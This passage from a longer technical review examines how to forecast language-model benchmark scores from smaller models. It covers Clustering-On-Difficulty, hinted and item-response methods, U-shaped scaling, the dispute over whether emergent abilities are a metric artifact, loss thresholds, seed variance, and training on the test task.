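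Unequal difficulty also distorts two-stage forecasts, which convert a predicted average loss to a score. If a question has only one correct answer and the model's loss (negative log-likelihood) on that answer is *L*, the pass rate is *e*^(−*L*). The benchmark score is the average of *e*^(−*L*) over the questions. A forecaster who starts from the mean loss μ instead gets *e*^(−μ), the geometric mean of the pass rates.

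To estimate the gap, expand *e*^(−*L*) around the mean:

*e*^(−*L*) ≈ *e*^(−μ)[1 − (*L* − μ) + (*L* − μ)²/2].

Averaged over the questions, the middle term vanishes and (*L* − μ)² becomes the variance σ², so

E[*e*^(−*L*)] ≈ *e*^(−μ)(1 + σ²/2).

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, uses a different correction. It adds σ²/(2μ) to *e*^(−μ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the loss. Three pairs of questions show the difference.

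| Losses on the two questions | *e*^(−μ) | With the correction derived above | With the ByteDance correction | Actual average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 36.8% | 41.4% | 49.3% | 41.5% |
| 3.5 and 4.5 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| 1 and 7 | 1.8% | 10.1% | 114% | 18.4% |

The mistake is in the proof of the main theorem, in the paper's appendix. The proof uses a lemma, which correctly states that the ordinary mean of a set of numbers exceeds their geometric mean by about σ²/(2μ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of those numbers. The numbers being averaged are pass rates, but the proof uses the mean and variance of the losses.

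Xu and colleagues leave the correction out of the formula they fit, so the mistake doesn't enter their forecasts. The mistake does affect their condition for when the correction can safely be left out. They require σ²/μ² to be small, but the relative gap depends only on σ². If losses follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, σ²/μ² is 0.04, yet the average pass rate is *e*², or about 7.4, times the rate calculated from the mean loss. Even the right correction is an approximation that works only for small spreads, as the last row of the table shows.

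The gap also changes as models grow, which distorts the forecast. If each step in compute halves the losses of the two questions, which start at 1 and 7, both questions follow OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 exactly. Their average pass rate is 18.4% at first and 31.8% one step later. A forecaster who fits the same formula to these two averages predicts 70% three steps after that, when the actual average is 79%. Fitting each question separately and then averaging the predictions would give the correct 79%.

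*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* makes a related complaint about the loss itself, which is already an average over tokens and hides differences between them.

### Clustering-On-Difficulty

Curves for single questions are noisy, and a curve for the whole benchmark combines questions on which performance improves in different ways. Xu and colleagues try a compromise called Clustering-On-Difficulty. They trained nine models, with 122 million to 70 billion parameters, on the same mixture of data and used the eight smaller ones to predict the performance of the largest. That model took about 27 times as much compute to train as the next largest.

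The method starts by measuring how hard each question is for each small model. Every small model answers every question 100 times, as do the copies saved just before and after it in training, to average out short-term fluctuations. This gives each question a list of pass rates, ordered by model size. The team sets aside questions that no small model ever solved.

A clustering algorithm then groups questions with similar lists, so a question that is hard for every small model lands in a different group from one that only the smallest models fail. The algorithm limits how far a question may be from the centre of its group and requires at least ten questions per group. Some questions fit no group and are left out.

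For each group, the team fits

*y*(*C*) = *g* + (1 − *g*)exp(−*aC*^(−*b*) − *c*),

where *C* is compute and *y* is accuracy. The constant *g* is the level that guessing gives. The constants *a* and *b* set how accuracy rises with compute, and *c* allows for a ceiling below 100%. With *g* = 0 and *c* = 0.1, for example, accuracy levels off at *e*^(−0.1), or 90%.

The team keeps only the groups of questions whose curves clearly rise and don't level off too low. It extends each remaining curve to the large model's compute and averages the results, weighted by the number of questions in each group, to get a forecast for the kept subset.

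The last step turns the forecast for the subset into one for the full benchmark. The team knows each small model's accuracy on the subset and on all questions. It fits a smooth curve to these pairs, constrained to pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and reads off the full-benchmark accuracy that corresponds to the subset forecast.

This last step matters more for some benchmarks than for others. The team kept 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro and 77% in MATH, but only 53% in BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Results on some BBH questions were erratic and improved little as compute grew. Even if a forecaster knew that a model would score 80% on the kept part of BBH, the full score could be anything from 43% to 89%, depending on the other questions.

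### How much the outside model contributes

The small models' results can't show how the curve from subset accuracy to full-benchmark accuracy continues at high scores. Xu and colleagues therefore use an existing large model as an anchor. They add a point to the curve for the accuracy of Qwen2-72B, an open model from another developer, on the subset and on the full benchmark.

With the anchor, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 percentage points. The table compares this with four other methods and two reduced versions of Clustering-On-Difficulty. The last row is a simple check that can be calculated from the published scores by assuming that the new model will score exactly what Qwen2-72B scored.

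| Forecast of the 70-billion-parameter model | Mean error (points) | Worst error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential-type curve per benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Curve fitted to average pass rates | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Power law in several segments | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Two-stage forecast through loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| Difficulty groups without the mapping to the full benchmark | 2.24 | 5.26 |
| Full method without the anchor | 2.65 | 4.98 |
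| Full method with the anchor | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| *Copying Qwen2-72B's scores* | *2.62* | *5.96* |

Using the scores of the outside model, Qwen2-72B, as the forecast beats all four rival methods and does about as well as the full method without its anchor. It and the model being forecast are similar in size, and they score within one point of each other on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and the reading test DROP.

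The method still improves on using the anchor's score alone. On MATH, the anchor, Qwen2-72B, scored five points higher than the new model, but the anchored forecast was off by only 0.8. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, the anchor scored six points higher and the forecast was off by 1.6. The team also gave the anchor to two of the rival methods as an extra point for their curves. The single exponential-type curve hardly improved, and the segmented power law's mean error fell from 5.17 to 3.60, still more than double that of Clustering-On-Difficulty. This supports the team's argument that different models share a similar relation between subset and full score, even when their scores improve differently with compute.

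But a developer who trains the most capable model yet has no anchor at that level, so the relevant figure is closer to 2.65. Grouping the questions without discarding any did slightly better, at 2.24. The evidence for sorting questions by difficulty is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for predicting a benchmark from a selected half of its questions depends heavily on the outside model.

The results also depend on the clustering algorithm. When the team replaced its own algorithm with K-means, a standard one, the mean error was 3.06, about the same as the best rival's. With the original version of the team's algorithm, which has no limit on distance from the centre, the error was 2.51. The team ran these comparisons on the same eight benchmarks and the same large model as the main test, so the team's settings may suit those benchmarks and that model better than others.

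The paper is inconsistent about whether the target model's results were used in the grouping, which makes the test harder to judge. The team says it left them out, which leaves eight pass rates per question. But the appendix describes the lists as having nine entries, the total number of models including the target. The number nine appears only in the calculation of an upper limit on group size, so it may be a slip.

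Forecasts for other kinds of training were less accurate. The team reused its groups to predict a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its parameters for each token, on seven benchmarks. The mean error was 3.11 points, and the largest was 8.11, on the coding test MBPP. Grouping hardly helped, since a single exponential-type curve had a mean error of 3.95 and a largest error of 7.86. For the 70-billion-parameter model after a final phase of training on higher-quality data, the mean error was 2.18 and the largest was 4.76.

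### Keeping the hard questions

Other methods try to avoid discarding questions, and they too need information from outside the small models. Van Adrichem and colleagues keep every question and make it easier by degrees. Besides showing a model part of a worked solution, they sometimes let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. They then fit one formula to all the results:

accuracy = max(*F*, *L* + (*A* − *L*)σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)).

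Here σ is the standard S-curve, *C* is the logarithm of compute or model size, and *H* is the amount of help. *F* is a floor, and *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Setting *H* to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark. The formula assumes that help can substitute for scale at a constant rate, β₂/β₁, so that a small model's performance with plenty of help is evidence of how a large model would perform without any.

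For the Delphi models, a hinted forecast from runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOP was within 3 points of the 10²³ FLOP model's actual GSM8K score of 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same runs was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. But hints require worked solutions or a stronger model, and neither may exist for problems that nobody can yet solve. In the Delphi test, the helper was Llama 3.1 8B with the solution in its prompt.

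*Item Response Scaling Laws* uses the theory of school testing to estimate an ability for each model and a few characteristics, such as difficulty, for each question. For the paper's 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions, this replaces about 250 million separate pass rates with a set of estimates whose size is proportional to the number of models plus questions. After calibration on existing models' answers, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to match or beat ordinary scaling estimates that used far more questions.

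In its simplest form, this kind of model assumes that greater ability helps on every question. Clustering-On-Difficulty also works best when that is true, because it discards groups of questions on which scores don't improve. On some benchmarks, though, performance on certain questions seems to fall as AI models get larger, then rise.

### Easy and hard questions with opposite trends

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. To score an answer, they divided the probability the model gave the correct option by the total it gave all the listed options. They then subtracted this share from 1, squared the result and made it negative, so that higher scores are better. A share of 0.25 scores −0.56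 and a share of 1 scores 0.

Average accuracy on MMLU stays nearly flat up to about 3 × 10²² FLOP and then rises sharply. Below that threshold, easy and hard questions follow different trends. Scores on the easiest questions rise with compute, fall, and then climb steadily. Wu and Lo call the initial rise and fall an inverted U. Scores on the hardest questions fall and then rise, in a U shape. The two trends roughly cancel, so the average barely moves until both groups improve together. The pattern also appears, with varying clarity, on five smaller tests, including arithmetic and questions in Persian.

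If this is right, the flat average hides changes in performance that a forecaster could use. Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that models learn to follow before they learn to ignore it. One MMLU question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the small models gave a probability of 29% to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, in which larger networks first do worse on new data and then better.

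However, sorting the questions this way could produce a similar pattern by itself. Wu and Lo define a question's difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold, then plot the same models' scores on each group. Those models score close to the 25% that guessing gives on MMLU, so a question may count as easy only because they guessed it correctly. The easiest group includes a question about roughly what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would find easy.

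In a hypothetical example, five models of increasing size guess at random on questions with four options. The middle three always give the same answer as each other, perhaps because their training text was similar, while the smallest and largest guess independently. If we sort the questions by how many models got them right, the easiest quarter consists of exactly the questions that the middle three got right.

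| Accuracy | Smallest model | Three middle models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Other questions | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| All questions | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The easy questions show an inverted U, the hard ones show a U, and the average is flat, even though no model has gained or lost any ability. This pattern is a more complex case of the regression to the mean that may have affected GPT-4's easiest group.

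The example doesn't prove that sorting explains the MMLU results, and the question about heat looks like a real distraction. A good test would be to sort the questions using some model families and plot the results of others. Wu and Lo varied the number of groups, the cutoff and the fitted curves, but they did not separate the models used for sorting from the models plotted.

The other results fit both explanations. The opposite trends don't appear on ARC or HellaSwag, where accuracy improves steadily with scale. Those tests may contain fewer distractions, or the small models may do well enough on them for the sorting to depend less on luck.

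The choice of score matters too. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, the inverted U remained on the easiest questions, but accuracy on the hardest questions fell to nearly zero and mostly stayed there. When they used the correct option's full probability instead of its share among the options, scores on the arithmetic and Persian tests no longer fell anywhere as compute grew. The declines on those two tests therefore came from the wrong options gaining probability, not from the correct option losing it.

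### Forecasting the rise with Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo turned the two trends into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It sorts questions into easy, medium and hard groups, using only models below the threshold. It then fits separate polynomials to the easy and hard groups' scores, extends both beyond the threshold and averages them. The method ignores the medium group because its scores lie between the other two. Finally, it converts the average into accuracy using a straight line fitted to the small models, and shifts the result by a constant to match those models' mean accuracy.

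On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models did not. On arithmetic, the S-curve gave a decent forecast but missed the acceleration. On an analogy test where accuracy was slightly declining, the S-curve was flat, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise but somewhat overestimated its size.

These successes are weaker than they seem because the method relies on knowing the outcome. Wu and Lo set the threshold by looking at the accuracy plot and marking where the sharp rise begins. A forecaster who had only the small models would see a flat line and couldn't know how far away the rise was. When Wu and Lo lowered the MMLU cutoff from 3 × 10²² to 2 × 10²² FLOP and kept the same polynomials, the forecast no longer followed the trend.

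The team also chose the polynomials to suit the shapes it expected. It used degree 2 for the hard questions, because a parabola is U-shaped, and degree 5 for the easy ones, which allows a rise, a fall and another rise. A parabola fitted to a slowing decline must eventually turn upward, whether or not the models' scores do. Suppose three models, at equal steps in compute, score −0.60, −0.66 and −0.68 on the hard group. The scores have only fallen, but the parabola through them reaches −0.18 five steps later and exceeds the maximum possible score of 0 one step after that. If the third score were −0.70, the forecast five steps later would be −0.60.

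Other degrees gave worse forecasts. Degrees 4 and 6 failed on the hard questions, degree 7 failed on the easy ones, and degree 3 was too flat for the easy questions in the Persian test. Wu and Lo also tried a simpler method that uses only the hard group's parabola, raised to meet the average score at the cutoff. On MMLU and the Persian test, assuming this U shape was enough to forecast the rise better than the S-curve did, but the S-curve did better on arithmetic.

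## The dispute over whether sudden new abilities are a measurement artifact

The sharp rise in MMLU scores that Wu and Lo tried to forecast is a standard example of an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the term "emergent" to G. H. Lewes in 1877. The physicist Philip Anderson popularized the idea in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", which argues that large systems have properties nobody could foresee from knowing their parts.

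Wei and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They claimed that these abilities appear sharply, with scores staying near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rising well above it. They also claimed that the abilities are unpredictable, because the smaller models' scores don't show where the rise will begin.

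Three-digit addition is a typical case. Berti and colleagues quote results from Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest model is about 13 times the size of the next largest, so these figures can't show how sudden the change was.

Experts also misjudged what scale would do. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence, GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it saw one worked example. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM, which had the same general design but about eight times the training compute, later did better than guessing.

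Many of the examples of sudden new abilities come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Its developers noticed that some jumps in scores disappeared when they gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues accepted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress on long answers, but they considered this an incomplete explanation because scores also rose suddenly on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

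### How gradual progress can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) generalizes the point about scoring. It argues that models improve gradually and that the metric makes this improvement look like a jump.

Suppose a correct answer has *L* tokens, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Under exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right, accuracy is *p*^*L*. Token edit distance instead counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the model's answer. If the model's only errors are wrong tokens in place of right ones, the distance averages *L*(1 − *p*).

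| Chance of getting each token right | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right | Average wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.25 |

If a family of models improved from 80% to 95% accuracy per token, the share of 20-token answers it got entirely right would rise from 1% to 36%. The plot would look like a breakthrough, although per-token accuracy had improved gradually.

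A test with too few questions can also exaggerate the effect, because it gives small models a score of zero when their true accuracy is merely low. So can a model family with only a few large models, because it leaves a wide gap in the data where the rise occurs. The assumption that errors are independent isn't true of real models, as the team acknowledges, but the curves it produces look much like the published ones.

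### Testing the explanation on GPT-3, BIG-bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest model. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved much more evenly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit in the answer, as *p*^*L* predicts.

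Berti and colleagues object that the edit-distance curves still have irregularities, and that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If each digit is one token, answering 2724 instead of 9724 is an error of only one edit, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that the plot with more test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. This is a fair objection to the claim that the jump disappears, but it matters less for forecasting, since a straight line on a logarithmic axis would be just as useful. The greater weakness is that there are only four models, the largest 26 times the size of the next, and almost any four improving scores can look smooth.

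For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues had only published scores to work with. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, had labelled by hand the combinations of task, metric and model family that showed emergence. More than 92% of them used one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This figure describes where the labelled cases occurred, not how many emergent abilities would vanish under a better metric. It would also prove little if those two metrics accounted for most of BIG-bench's scores. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the other metrics rarely showed a jump.

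They also used an automatic emergence score, which divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the median change from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues argue that the cutoff of 100 was too strict, since a family scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% gets only 8.5. The score is a strange measure of a jump because it depends heavily on how flat the results are before the jump. If the first three results were 5.0%, 5.1% and 5.2%, the score would be 850, a hundred times higher, although the final jump would have grown only from 70 to about 85 percentage points.

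Changing the metric is a more direct test. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test that had originally shown emergence.

In the last test, the team produced jumps on purpose. It trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. It got similar results when it required a network to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way.

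In a May 2023 preprint of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, they call it possibly responsible for some of them. In both versions, they say the results do not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They also warn that BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would probably look emergent by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

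### Sharp but predictable, smooth but unpredictable

The two sides of this dispute often answer different questions: whether a score rises sharply on a particular metric, whether anything changes suddenly inside the model, or whether anyone could have forecast the rise from smaller models. The arithmetic test mainly provides evidence about the metric. It also provides some indirect evidence about the model, but it doesn't include a forecast.

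A sharp rise in accuracy can be easy to forecast. Suppose the loss per token is 2 in the smallest model of a family and halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. Accuracy on five-token answers is then 0.005%, 0.7%, 8%, 29% and 54% for the first five models. On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the two smallest models would score close to zero, and scores would then climb rapidly. But −ln(accuracy) halves at every step, from 10 to 5 to 2.5, so a forecaster who had measured the two smallest models precisely could predict the rest. Those measurements require many attempts, since the smallest model succeeds about once in 22,000, but Hu and colleagues built PassUntil for this kind of measurement.

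Even an abrupt change inside a model may follow a rule. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) studies small language models that learn an artificial language in which entities have properties. It compares the appearance of abilities to percolation, in which scattered links in a network suddenly join into one large cluster once there are enough of them. If the comparison holds, percolation theory can predict how the transition point moves. For some of the tests, the paper predicts that the transition point grows roughly as the square root of the number of properties, so an ability would take about twice as long to appear with four times as many properties. Nobody has a comparable rule for the tasks in BIG-bench.

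A smooth curve, however, may not be enough to forecast how often a model will answer correctly. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a large model's five-token answers will have an average edit distance of 0.5, or half a wrong token per answer. With that same average, exact-match accuracy will be 59% if errors are independent, 90% if the model gets every token wrong in a tenth of its answers and makes no mistakes in the rest, and 50% if it never makes more than one mistake per answer.

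Jason Wei made the practical side of this argument in a 2023 reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is no use to them even if a metric gives it partial credit. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the score people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. This was a reasonable criticism in 2023. Forecasters have since had some success, for example with PassUntil and van Adrichem and colleagues' hints, though mostly over short ranges or with outside help. Even with PassUntil's fine measurements, some tasks improved faster than Hu and colleagues' formula allowed.

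The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the mathematics of the 2023 paper but draws a different conclusion. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, he describes an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to clear a series of hurdles, and one failure can ruin the result. Forecasters may not know what the hurdles are until a model has solved the task.

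If a larger model will succeed at each step 99% of the time, it will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. A forecaster who knew the per-step success rate exactly but didn't know the number of steps would forecast poorly. On this view, multiplying probabilities explains both why abilities appear suddenly and why they are hard to forecast.

### Thresholds in training loss

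Du, Zeng and colleagues found that some sudden abilities remain on metrics that change gradually, which is evidence that harsh scoring does not produce all of them (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, tested copies saved during training on twelve benchmarks, and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores.

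On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models of every size stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then climbed gradually instead of jumping, but a forecaster who had seen only the flat part of the curve still couldn't have predicted the rise.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two gradual metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved before the threshold but never fell below 0.75, the score for giving four options equal probability. A model can approach 0.75 without learning any answers. Suppose the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, and a model always gives option A a probability of 70% and the others 10% each.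 Its Brier score is 1.02, and dropping its preference for A improves the score to 0.75. A smoothly improving Brier score is therefore not always evidence of hidden progress, which also weakens the evidence from the LaMDA test in the 2023 paper.

It is less clear what the models learned at the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, a model answers with the letter of an option, and the OLMES experiments described earlier showed that a model can stay at chance on letters while it is already improving on the full text of the options. The models may therefore have been learning to answer with letters rather than acquiring the knowledge that the exams test. Wu and Lo's opposing trends on easy and hard questions could also explain the flat start. Du and colleagues report only exact match for the two versions of GSM8K, so *p*^*L* could still explain the pattern on those.

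Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This would help forecasters only once someone had observed the threshold. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.7, a model's loss is 2.4, and the part above 1.7 is proportional to the number of parameters to the power −0.3. Reaching the threshold will take a model about 3 times as large if the threshold is 2.2, but about 6.5 times as large if it is 2.1. A threshold from one set of models also can't simply be applied to another, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different emergent abilities after a change in the data.

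Some sharp changes appear in the loss itself. Gu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that developed OLMES, trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. According to Berti and colleagues, how well the models learned the biographies changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. The changes remained when Gu's team measured loss on new text. Jason Wei's reply includes a BIG-bench example, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, on which the loss curve also bends suddenly.

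A metric can produce a jump in scores even if it gives partial credit, so such a jump is weaker evidence that an ability emerged suddenly. Defenders of emergence cite French–English translation, where scores jump on BLEU, a metric that rewards partly correct translations. But BLEU multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences and takes a root of the product. In the version Schaeffer and colleagues describe, a perfect three-word translation scores 0 because it contains no four-word sequence.

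A sudden drop in loss still doesn't prove that everything inside the model changed suddenly. Barak and colleagues trained networks on parity problems, in which the network must work out whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. Error and loss both fell abruptly, but the weights on the relevant positions had been growing gradually. Conversely, Michaud and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model learns many small, separate skills, each of which could appear abruptly while the average loss over all of them falls smoothly.

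### Differences between training runs

Most scaling curves show a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Some seeds produced a smooth curve and others a sudden jump.

In one of their tasks, models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. They trained models with 200 random seeds at each size, and at many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the rest had not. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and the average accuracy of those runs also rose gradually for the most part, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

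An invented example shows how this affects a scaling curve. Suppose a successful run scores 80% and a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success is 30% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 70% for a large one. The average scores over many seeds are 24%, 40% and 56%. With only one run per size, the curve has a 49% chance of jumping once from 0% to 80%, and there is a 30% chance that a larger model will score lower than a smaller one.

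The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. The same happened in an experiment with MMLU. Training 80 large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so the team took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its final layers at random and trained it further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

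| Multiple-choice share of the further training | Result for the 0.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs score near 0 |
| 10% | Some runs score near 0, the others 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All runs score around 25% or more |

When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training mixture, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or more. With the same mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's loss again fell into separate clusters, which were very unlikely to be due to chance according to a statistical test. Ordinary training loss showed no clusters, so a forecast based on it would not have shown the difference.

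Guessing on a four-option test would give a score of 25%, so a score near zero means that a model isn't giving valid answers. The clusters on MMLU therefore seem to separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that hadn't. The models had also lost part of their earlier training, so it is unclear how often full training runs of a large model would split this way.

If success depends partly on luck, a forecast for a single large run should be a probability, and estimating it requires several small runs at each size. These results also don't rule out a true threshold. Addition models with only one layer never succeeded at adding the longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared quite suddenly at three layers, well before success became the most common result.

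### Learning the task or learning the test

The answer format is also important in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), where Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt examine 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They define training on the test task as using knowledge of an evaluation to choose training data, for example by including many questions in the same style. This differs from leaking the test questions, and they consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable.

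Given the same compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Researchers then trained every model further on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. This took very little compute compared with the original training, but it reduced the newer models' lead to half a point on each benchmark.

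Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that as models get more training on the test task, sudden improvement gradually disappears and progress becomes visible and predictable at much smaller scales. This happens even on MMLU, where changing the metric doesn't remove the flat stretch in performance among small models.

The team compared two formats of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag to check whether newer models had memorised the answers. Newer models had no clear advantage when the evaluator scored the text of each option, but they had a large advantage when the same questions came with lettered options. Familiarity with the format explains this better than leaked answers do. The maths results are harder to interpret, because 600,000 worked examples could teach a model both mathematics and the style of the test.

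Other experiments show that the model size or point in training at which an ability seems to appear depends on how the question is asked. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on analogies. Early in training, the model did better when it chose between answers than when it wrote one. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) follows a set of facts through training and tests them in several question formats.

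| Format | Training steps before the ability appeared |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence or filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Multiple choice with a negated question | 868,000 |
| Judging whether a statement is true | Not until a later stage of training |

A forecaster who used only negated questions would have seen a new ability appear after 868,000 steps, although the model had been able to complete sentences about such facts for most of its training. The later change was still real, because a model that can complete those sentences but can't handle negated questions lacks an ability.

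The practical lesson for forecasters is to train small models briefly on the kind of task in question before testing them. This may reveal a trend that would not show up without the extra training, but the resulting curve predicts how a large model will perform after the same training. A safety evaluator may want that forecast, since other people could train the model this way after its release. A customer who will use the model without further training needs a different forecast.

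### Definitions and opinion in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers now think that benchmark curves are the wrong place to look for emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose argument Berti and colleagues adopt, draw on how physicists use the word. They call an ability emergent only if the model has organised itself so that a much simpler description of its internal workings is enough to predict its behaviour, as when physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of by its molecules. By this definition, whether benchmark scores rise smoothly or suddenly doesn't establish whether an ability is emergent. The definition is useful for studying how models work, but it doesn't tell a forecaster when an ability will appear.

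Sun and Wang (2025) looked at many more models than anyone had before. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve benchmarks. Scores changed gradually, though in waves and sometimes downward. The large sample makes this good evidence about the average model, but averaging can hide jumps. If ten model families each jumped from 0 to 80% at a different size, their average would rise by only 8 points at a time.

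General accounts still contradict each other. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, credits Wei and colleagues with making the comparison to physical phase transitions "concrete and rigorous". This overstates their 2022 paper, which showed curves through small numbers of models and offered no theory of where a transition should occur. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness of new abilities contested, but repeats the claim that the underlying loss and token probabilities follow a smooth, predictable power law. The experiments with invented biographies and with many random seeds show that they don't always do so.

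Researchers who have examined the question closely now mostly reject both extremes. Zhao and colleagues criticise both camps, and Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in their final version that some abilities might appear abruptly while others seem sudden only because of the metric. The metric explanation is strongest for tasks such as arithmetic, when long answers are scored by exact match. It is weaker for multiple-choice tests, where learning the answer format and shifts among the wrong options seem to matter more. Berti and colleagues lean towards real transitions inside the model, with some evidence from controlled experiments. They also note that researchers have identified internal mechanisms for only a handful of abilities, while most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested.

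## Benchmarks made of questions that models failed

Some of the steepest rises in AI scores come from benchmarks that exclude questions models could already answer. Excluding them is reasonable, because a test on which every model scores 95% is no use for comparing them. But it makes the first scores low regardless of what the models can do, and affects how quickly later scores rise and where they stop.

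### Three selection rules

For *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 science questions from school exams and tested two simple programs on them. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that matched the question and one of the options. The other picked the option whose words most often appeared close to the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became ARC-Challenge, and the rest became ARC-Easy.

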